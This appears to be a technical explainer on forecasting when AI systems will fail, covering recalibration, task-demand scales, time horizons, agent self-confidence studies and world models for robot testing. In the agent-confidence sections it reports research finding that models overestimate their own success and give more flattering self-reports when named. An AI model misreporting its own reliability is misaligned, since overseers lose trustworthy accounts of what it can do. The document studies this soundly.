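An assessor may rank requests well but give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Recalibration* corrects this by fitting a second, very small model to records that the assessor has not seen. In the method known as Platt scaling, that model is

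new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

The forecasts of 5% for routine requests and 60% for disputed ones were five times too high. Setting *a* = −2.31 and *b* = 0.78 corrects them to 1% and 12%.

The number *b* is the *calibration slope*. A slope below 1 means that the original forecasts were too extreme. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. Its models predicted which batteries would wear out, with an AUROC above 0.97 in several settings, but the calibration slope for wear-out by the thousandth charging cycle was only 0.16 to 0.26. Each of those slope estimates used only 33 batteries, which is too few to trust the slope as a correction.

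### Ability and difficulty

Exam designers have their own outcome model, *item response theory*. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty *d*, and passes the difference through a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−*c*(θ − *d*)),

where *c* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With *c* = 1, an ability two units above the difficulty gives 88%.

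For AI, the test-takers are systems and the questions are tasks. Analysts estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems solved which tasks. They can then estimate a new system's ability from a few of those tasks and predict its results on the rest.

A task outside the table has no difficulty estimate, because the estimate comes from earlier systems' results on that task. The refund shop could estimate the difficulty of last month's requests by running five versions of its agent on them, but it would still have no estimate for a request that arrives today. The estimates also depend on which systems and tasks are in the table, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. An old variant of the theory, the linear logistic test model, can estimate the difficulty of a new task because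 it calculates difficulty from the task's features. The tester then has to find features that make tasks hard.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each runs from 0 to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples for every level. A classic puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

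The researchers had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86). They then ran 15 language models on the questions and compared the ratings with the results. For example, if a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is 2.

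An ability here is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time when no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest ones 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, this one also doesn't depend on how other models did.

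To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each language model, with the 19 numbers as features. They compared these forests with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from the text of the question. The table averages results over the 15 language models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. *Calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across bins of similar forecasts, so lower is better.

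| Features | Familiar tasks: AUROC | Calibration error | New tasks: AUROC | Calibration error | New benchmarks: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Question text (trained Llama) | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama ranked questions as well as the rated demands did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for an assessor that used the ratings. The ratings were clearly better on benchmarks that were not in the training data. On those benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on average, and for GPT-4o they scored 0.398, so they tended to rank its failures above its successes. A demand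 for logical reasoning means the same thing in chemistry and law, whereas an embedding that shows a question resembles earlier chemistry questions doesn't help with a legal one.

A forecast that assigns every question the model's average accuracy can't rank questions by how likely the model is to fail them, and it stays calibrated only while the mix of questions stays the same.

The ratings worked least well on new tasks for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, which is where a tester would now most want them. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Models have improved greatly since o1, so a test for current models would need much harder questions and probably levels above 5. The questions are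 also text to be answered in one go, and they include few of the changing situations that an agent meets. The refund shop could rate how much critical thinking a dispute demands, but it would have to check for itself whether the rating predicts failure.

### Predicting a new model from a few trials

An assessor trained on one model's results needs a new set of trials whenever the model changes. To reduce the number of new trials, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo trained one assessor on the results of many models, and described each model by which of about 100 *reference tasks* it had solved. To predict whether a new model will succeed at a task, a tester runs the model on the reference tasks, then gives the existing assessor those results and the features of the task.

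The tests used two collections, the first with 4,285 questions and 30 language models from several companies. The second had 37,529 questions and 14 OpenAI models, with every version of GPT-4 kept out of the training. On familiar kinds of question, predictions based on 100 trials of the new model were nearly as accurate as those of an assessor trained on thousands. Using more reference tasks improved the predictions little, and choosing the tasks at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or item response theory.

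Results were worse when the researchers held out whole subjects, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. On some of these, even an assessor with the new model's full training record predicted poorly, so more reference tasks would not have solved the problem. The researchers suggest that the embeddings may miss what matters, or that these models are hard to predict on unfamiliar questions.

### How many tasks can be accepted

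The shop needs to know how many requests it can safely leave to the agent, which an AUROC does not show. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures this. It ranks tasks by the assessor's forecast, rejects the riskiest, and records the language model's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this at every cut-off gives an *accuracy–rejection curve*. The curve shows the *predictably valid region*, the largest share of tasks that a user can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

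Suppose the refund shop will tolerate errors on 1.5% of the requests it accepts. An assessor that recognises disputes can accept all the routine requests, which are 90% of the total, at an error rate of 1%, while one that forecasts a 2.1% error rate for every request can accept none. The measure scores the system and the assessor together because scoring the assessor alone would favour useless systems, such as a model that always fails and is therefore perfectly predictable.

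PredictaBoard paired 41 language models with assessors, which predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Each assessor used one of four kinds of text features and one of three kinds of classifier, making 492 pairs in total. The assessors did not use the model's answers or its reported confidence. On questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, most assessors did little better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept many questions if the user tolerated a 20% error rate, far fewer at 10%, and almost none at limits stricter than 5%. They could accept a smaller share of questions on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on.

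These results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, even for similar methods. Word embeddings scored 0.805 in their study. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. A collection of 20 benchmarks contains very easy and very hard questions, which are simple to tell apart, while the questions in a single exam are more alike. The refund shop should therefore compare assessors on its own requests rather than expect an AUROC from a broad benchmark to carry over.

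People do no better on their own. In a 2024 experiment by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, which Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues cite, participants predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

### Task length as the only feature

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses an outcome model with one feature, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

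ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*,

where *p* is now the probability of success and *t* is the human time. Each AI system has its own α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The *time horizon* *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. Substituting it gives

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β log₂(*h*/*t*),

essentially the form that *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies to mathematics problems. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so it can predict success on an unseen task once someone has timed a person on it.

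Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours, so it fails half of all 27-hour tasks, and the slope β is 1. For 99% success, the log-odds of success must be ln 99 = 4.6, so the task must be shorter than the horizon by a factor of 2^4.6, or about 24, which makes it 67 minutes long. This limit depends heavily on the slope.

| Assumed slope per doubling | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
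|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 hours | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 | 10.3 hours | 67 minutes |
| 2 | 16.7 hours | 5.5 hours |

Even if the slope is right, the 99% figure depends on the curve holding its shape far from the halfway point. If a tool crashes in 2% of runs whatever the task, the system can't reach 99% success on any task, however short.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the straight-line relation fails for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's set of 228 tasks, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose across that range, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. For a system with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the straight line predicts failure on 3.5% of 30-minute tasks and 0.07% of 2-minute tasks. If those tasks are almost equally hard for the system, the two failure rates should be nearly equal.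 The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better under a set of proper scoring rules.

Human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially as companies released new models, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

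Long tasks are also scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of success on METR's software tasks at a length of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a slope of 1, that interval would put the length for 99% success between 13 minutes and 2.7 hours.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. To estimate a time horizon for handling refunds, a shop would have to time its own staff and run its own trials of the AI system.

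### Where assessors go wrong

An assessor can only base forecasts on features that were recorded. Suppose the courier's delivery photo is missing in 30% of disputes, and the refund agent fails on 33% of those but only 3% of the rest, for an average of 12%. If the records don't include whether there was a photo, the assessor will forecast 12% for every dispute, which is too low for disputes without a photo and too high for the rest. More trials recorded the same way will only make the assessor more certain of the 12%.

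With a new kind of task, the forecast can be wrong without any visible sign. The shop's logistic regression has one feature, so it gives an undisputed gift-card refund the routine forecast of 1%, even if no trial ever involved a gift card. The tester can guard against this by comparing each new request with the training records and sending unfamiliar ones to a person. That check works only if the features register the difference. (A new mix of familiar requests is easier to handle, because the forecasts for each type may still hold.)

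An assessor can also have every relevant feature and still combine them wrongly. Suppose half the requests of each type involve orders over $100. Price makes no difference to routine requests, but the agent fails on 4% of cheap disputes and 20% of expensive ones. A logistic regression with one weight for disputes and one for price, fitted to a very long record, would give these forecasts:

| Request | True failure probability | Forecast |
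|---|---|---|
| Routine, up to $100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| Routine, over $100 | 1% | 1.4% |
| Disputed, up to $100 | 4% | 7.6% |
| Disputed, over $100 | 20% | 16.4% |

The average forecast matches the actual failure rate for all requests together (2.1%), for disputes (12%) and for expensive orders (2.9%). Logistic regression guarantees this match on its training records for any group that has its own yes-or-no feature. But the forecasts in all four rows are wrong, because the model multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for a high price in both types of request. A shop that let the agent handle any request with a forecast risk below 5% would needlessly hold back disputes over cheap orders.

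Adding a feature for expensive disputes would correct the error. Recalibrating the forecasts as a whole would not, since they are already right on average. But the tester has to notice the error first, which is hard with 1,000 requests because only 50 of them are expensive disputes. The failure rate observed in those 50 has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which is larger than the forecast's error of 3.6 points. To reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, half the forecast's error, the shop would need about 500 expensive disputes, or 10,000 requests in all.

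## Systems that predict their own success

An external assessor forecasts failure from the features of a task, before the attempt begins. A system can also forecast its own result and revise the forecast as it works. The quantity to estimate is then

P(this attempt succeeds | everything seen so far).

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this P(IS), short for "probability that I succeed".

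Before the refund agent starts on a disputed request, its chance of success is 88%. The agent then opens the courier's record. If the delivery photo is missing, as it is in 30% of disputes, the chance falls to 67%. Otherwise it rises to 97%. The average is still 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.88. Good forecasts can change a lot during one attempt, but their average across many attempts should stay the same from start to finish.

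An estimate made before the attempt helps the shop decide whether to give the agent the request. During the attempt, the shop could use an estimate to decide when to stop the agent or hand the case to a person. After the agent has drafted its decision, the shop could use an estimate to decide whether someone should check the draft before any money is transferred.

### Checking a robot's assumptions

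In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues start from the assumptions a robot's software relies on. One of their simulated robots had to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit. These assumptions included a camera with little noise, obstacles that stay still, and wheels that drive straight. The designers wrote a small program to check nearly every assumption throughout the run. They also measured progress, such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance covered.

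The checks describe the current moment as a list of numbers. The method finds the moments in past runs with the most similar numbers, then compares how long the rest of each run took with what the planner had expected. Suppose the robot has driven for 100 seconds, the planner expects 80 more, and the limit is 220. In the three closest matches, the rest of the run took 1.1, 1.4 and 2 times as long as planned, so they predict finishing times of 188, 212 and 260 seconds. The first two are within the limit. If the matches are weighted by similarity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%.

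In the maze, and in a second test with a real robot arm that arranged blocks, the checks on assumptions separated successes from failures early in the run, sooner than measures of progress did. But the forecasts depended on past runs that resembled the present one. When the researchers damaged a wheel about twice as badly as in any training run, the robot drove in circles. The checks registered the fault at once, but the forecast of success stayed high for some time because no past run showed what such a fault leads to. The method was also laborious. The maze robot's self-assessment took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the algorithms that drove the robot.

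### Asking a language model

Nobody has a comparable list of assumptions for a language model, so researchers usually ask the model for a probability of success, called its *verbal confidence*. Kaddour and colleagues collected these estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model made each forecast. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). The table gives 95% intervals for the two models where the study reports them.

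| Model | True success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. They ranked the tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, even though the later forecaster had more information, but the intervals are too wide to establish that difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. On one task, the forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success because a setting would be hard to identify without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

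Recalibration fixes only part of this. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the later forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling doesn't change how the forecasts rank the tasks, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. A user would learn that about a third of the patches work, but very little about which ones. The 0.01 also probably makes the forecasts look better calibrated than they are. Even if a forecaster correctly gave every task a 35% chance, the success rate in 100 new tasks would differ from 35% by about 4 percentage points on average, just by luck.

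Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its forecasts. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell equally on good and bad patches, which rescaling could have achieved with less compute. For the other two models, they fell further on bad patches, and the AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. With so few tasks, these gains could be due to chance.

Forecasts made partway through were no more useful for deciding when to stop. Claude's average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. None of these averages matched the success rate of 27%. The forecasts also fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so stopping the agent when its forecast dropped below a threshold would have ended some runs that were going to succeed.

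Models can judge finished work much better on some other tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models difficult research questions and recorded their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60. The researchers think this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch. Confidence became more informative after the last switch, but an observer can't tell at the time whether another will follow. Finished research may be easier to judge than code because an agent can compare its answer with every clue in the question, whereas a patch has to pass tests that the reviewer can't see.

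### Nine contracts

A forecast affects the outcome only if the agent or someone else acts on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The model could see earlier contracts and their results, and its instructions included a warning that a past failure was a sign of overconfidence.

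Half the contracts were solvable. The researchers drew these from 271 tasks that every model had solved and the rest from 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Leaving out the 676 tasks that only some models could solve probably made the choice easier than it would be in ordinary work.

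If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

½*a* − ½*b* dollars.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, as does one that declines every contract, while a model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. Profit can rise without a higher AUROC because a model that accepts everything doesn't use its ability to rank tasks. Just by becoming more selective, such a model can reach the point where it accepts 70% of solvable contracts and 30% of unsolvable ones, which earns it 20 cents per contract.

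The models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities of success. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a probability above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them, and these thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. But at the ninth contract, every model's average stated probability was still above 50%, although half the earlier contracts had been beyond its ability. The models were also cautious. Accepting a contract raises expected profit whenever the probability of success is above 50%, but the models required a higher probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's caution made up for much of its overconfidence.

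It is less clear that the probabilities caused the decisions. Each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the number it had just written. Barkan and colleagues also derived a utility function for each model, which describes how much the model values each level of profit. All of these functions rose with profit, but that adds little support because the formula gives a rising function for any threshold between 0 and 100%.

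The same researchers asked ten models to forecast their own success after every step of real software repairs. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before answering forecast no better than the others.

### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports how well three newer models forecast their own success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model made its forecast from the task description alone, and the paper compares that forecast with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts at the same task. *Overconfidence* in the table is the average forecast minus the true success rate, in percentage points. The last column, calculated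 from the success rates, gives the Brier score for always forecasting the model's average success rate.

| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Brier score on TBLite | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 41 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

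The strongest of the three models was the least overconfident, but none of them beat the constant forecast. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Recent models also misjudge how long their work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents built on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict their own running time. The agents mostly overestimated it, whereas people tend to underestimate how long a task will take them. This does not show whether the same models overestimate their chance of success.

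A model may also have little special knowledge of its own abilities. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in capability is specific to one model, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. It finds that models' self-reports reflect a general theory of how AI behaves, and that naming the model as the subject makes the reports more flattering. If so, an outside assessor with good features could predict a model's success as well as the model itself.

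### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent to make better forecasts. The agent is a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step it writes an action and its confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, each of its steps receives the final outcome *Y* as a label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward for the confidence is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score:

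*r* = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

Let *p* be the true probability of success given everything seen so far. With probability *p* the squared error is (1 − *c*)², and otherwise it is *c*². The expected reward is therefore

1 − [*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²]
= 1 − [*p* − 2*pc* + *c*²]
= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

The agent's choice of *c* affects only the last term, which is never negative and is zero when *c* = *p*. The agent therefore earns the most by reporting the true probability.

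But the agent also chooses the actions, and these change *p*. Under this reward alone, an agent that failed every time and always reported zero confidence would get a perfect score. Hathidara's live training therefore rewards success as well. It runs six attempts at the same task and scores each step by

(*Y* − the group's success rate) + (*r* − the group's average reward).

Training makes high-scoring steps more likely. In ALFWorld, the success rate stayed at about 20%, so the agent did not improve its forecasts by failing more often.

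Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts, without letting the agent act. The table gives the AUROC of the resulting confidence for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. The fourth column is a control that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column uses the trained confidence with the part explained by those two numbers removed.

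| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training produced large gains in all three environments, but the control did better than the trained agent in two of them. The exception is WebShop, where the result rests on only about 20 successes. The live ALFWorld tests show why the step number predicts so well. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 6% of steps came from successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted roughly four times as long. A late step is therefore very likely to belong to a failure, and a program that counts steps can predict this without any training. The remainders show that the trained agent also learned something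 else, since the same calculation for the untrained agent gives values close to 0.5.

The gains in calibration should also be compared with those from a constant forecast. Live training in ALFWorld, with four versions of the reward, cut the calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement comes from learning how rare success is. Forecasting the average success rate at every step would have produced Brier scores in the same range. In the first three steps of each attempt, where about 20% of steps lead to success, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157 and a constant forecast would have scored about 0.15 to 0.16, so the agents had learned a little more there than the average success rate.

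None of the live versions used the Brier reward alone. One added a small bonus, 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. This bonus changes the best report from *p* to (*p* + 0.2)/1.4. At an average success rate of 6%, that gives an average confidence of about 18%, and the trained agent's average was 16%. Some of the agent's remaining overconfidence was therefore optimal under this reward.

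### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Even in the first few steps, when the step number provides almost no information about the outcome, an agent can rank attempts well without knowing how any of them is going. Suppose the refund shop runs two requests ten times each. The agent succeeds nine times on the easy request and once on the hard one. It reports 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy request and 10% in every attempt at the hard one. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Yet it reports the same confidence in the failed attempt at the easy request as in the nine successful ones.

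A *within-task* AUROC exposes this by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task, then averaging over tasks. Difficulty is the same on both sides of each comparison, so the agent in this example scores 0.5. A *between-task* AUROC instead gives every attempt at a task that task's average confidence, which removes differences between attempts at the same task. Hathidara also removes the effect of the step number by comparing confidence at the same step of the same task. The shop can use knowledge of difficulty to choose which requests to give the agent, but to decide when to stop a bad attempt and start again, it needs to know whether that attempt is going worse than others at the same request would.

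Over the first three steps in ALFWorld, the between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 before training to between 0.848 and 0.897 afterwards, but only one of the four versions clearly improved. The within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. Hathidara had chosen the within-task measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it. The comparisons used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

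The agent clearly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, the AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while the within-task figure stayed near 0.5. This has some practical value. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.07. But an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format did about as well, so the gain may not come from the calibration reward.

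The studies of coding agents by Kaddour and colleagues and by Barkan and colleagues cannot make this distinction, because they compare different tasks rather than repeated attempts at the same task. Making it for a reliable system takes many runs, because the within-task comparison can use only tasks with both a success and a failure. If the refund shop made six attempts at each request, about 54% of disputed requests but only 6% of routine ones would produce both.

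## Simulating outcomes with a learned model of the environment

An assessor goes straight from a description of a task to a probability of failure. A *world model*, meaning a learned model of the environment, breaks the forecast into small steps. From records of earlier interaction, it learns

P(next state | history so far, action),

the probability of everything that could happen next when the system takes a given action. A tester can then let the policy act inside the model. The policy chooses an action, the model draws a next state at random from its forecast, the policy responds to that state, and so on until the task ends. If the tester runs 1,000 such rollouts from the same start and 120 fail, the estimated failure probability is 12%.

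Because the world model describes the environment and not the policy, a tester can use it to try out a policy that nobody has deployed yet. Each rollout is also a complete history, so the same 1,000 rollouts can show how long the task takes or how often the robot drops something. Robots are a natural use for this method, since real trials are slow and can break things. (For a language-model agent, the model would have to simulate the responses of tools and customers.)

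### An early case

Acharya and colleagues built a world model for each of two simulated robots. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target. The state is a short list of numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. They trained each model on runs with random actions so that it would cover many situations and not depend on one policy.

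The model is a *recurrent variational autoencoder*. "Recurrent" means that it keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. At each step it draws a few random numbers, and a neural network computes the next state from these numbers, the summary, the current state and the action, so different draws lead to different futures. During training, a second network computes suitable values for the random numbers from the recorded history, and a penalty keeps them close to a fixed distribution. When forecasting, the model draws the numbers from that distribution, without the second network.

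A forecast then takes five steps:

1. Observe the real starting state once.
2. Let the robot's planner propose many sequences of actions, score them with a simpler model of its own, and choose the first action of the best sequence.
3. Draw the next state from the world model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time limit.
5. Repeat the whole process many times from the same start, and count the outcomes.

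For one starting position in Pusher, 100 forecasts gave "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The same method gave a 4% chance that the ball would go faster than 0.8 metres per second.

To test the forecasts, the researchers used 1,000 starting conditions for each robot and compared the model with two simpler ones. The first had no memory and predicted the next state from the current one alone, using a bell curve for the uncertainty. The second had memory but no randomness, so it produced a single future from each starting condition, and its forecast of success was always 0 or 1. The table gives Brier scores.

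| Environment | Recurrent model | No memory | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden changes in arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The recurrent model did best every time. With noisy actions in CartPole, both simpler models scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

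### Doubt about the model itself

The 83% figure is correct only if the learned model is correct, however many rollouts the tester runs. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for randomness in the environment but not for uncertainty about the model's weights.

PETS, a method from 2018, uses an *ensemble* of world models. The tester trains several models on the same kind of data, each with different random starting weights and usually a different resampling of the records. The models tend to agree where records are plentiful, but their predictions diverge where records are scarce. Each rollout should use one model from start to finish, because switching models at every step would partly average out their disagreements.

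Suppose five models give success probabilities of 90%, 85%, 83%, 80% and 77%, which average 83%. These predictions are similar, and all of them imply that the task sometimes fails by chance. Five other models give 99%, 98%, 95%, 93% and 30%, which also average 83%, but here most of the uncertainty is about which model is right. A few real trials from the same starting state could resolve it.

Agreement among the models in an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned from the same records. If every recorded grasp succeeded, every model may predict that the next grasp will succeed too.

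### Video models of robots

The world models that roboticists built in 2026 mostly generate video. They take camera images and the robot's commands and produce the images that the cameras would show next, so testers can use policies that work directly from camera images.

Researchers have tested these models in two ways. In one, the policy acts inside the model, choosing each action based on the generated images. In the other, researchers replay actions that the policy chose during an earlier run. Only the first method forecasts the policy's choices. Replay tests whether the model can predict the consequences of given actions, but it requires a recording of the run whose outcome is being predicted. The recorded actions may also reveal that outcome, since a robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again.

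In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations from 22 types of robot. They ran eight versions of a policy inside it, and an image classifier judged from the generated frames whether each run had succeeded. They compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, rather than a real robot, so any difference between LIBERO and reality would add to the error they measured.

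*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HF-WM, a world model trained on videos of human hands as well as robots. The test used 540 real robot sessions, 90 for each of six policies. For each session, the model generated a video from the first image and the recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged the video.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also replayed recorded actions that four policies had taken in RoboTwin, a physics simulator. The tasks were hammering a block, passing a block from one hand to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. People judged the videos without knowing which world model or policy had produced them.

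In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the policies acted inside the model, and the results were compared with trials on a real robot. This is the most demanding combination, and it produced the lowest correlation. The correlation may be low partly because each policy had only 20 real trials. With that many, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect world model would not have matched the real results exactly.

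*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies inside its learned model and compared the results with a leaderboard based on real robots. GPT-4o scored each generated video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. If the video itself went wrong, for example because an object vanished, the policy kept credit for its progress up to that point. These scores can rank policies but are not success rates.

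| World model | Source of actions | Reference | Size of test | Correlation | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | Policy inside the model | Physics simulator | 8 policies, 300 starts each | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
| HF-WM | Recording | Real robots | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 | 2.4 points |
| DreamTrue | Recording | Physics simulator | 4 policies, 60 scenes each | 0.964 | 7.1 points |
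| PlayWorld | Policy inside the model | Real robot | 18 policies, 20 real and 50 simulated runs each | 0.877 | – |
| RoboWorld | Policy inside the model | Real robots | 8 policies, 4,186 simulated runs | 0.989 (progress score) | – |

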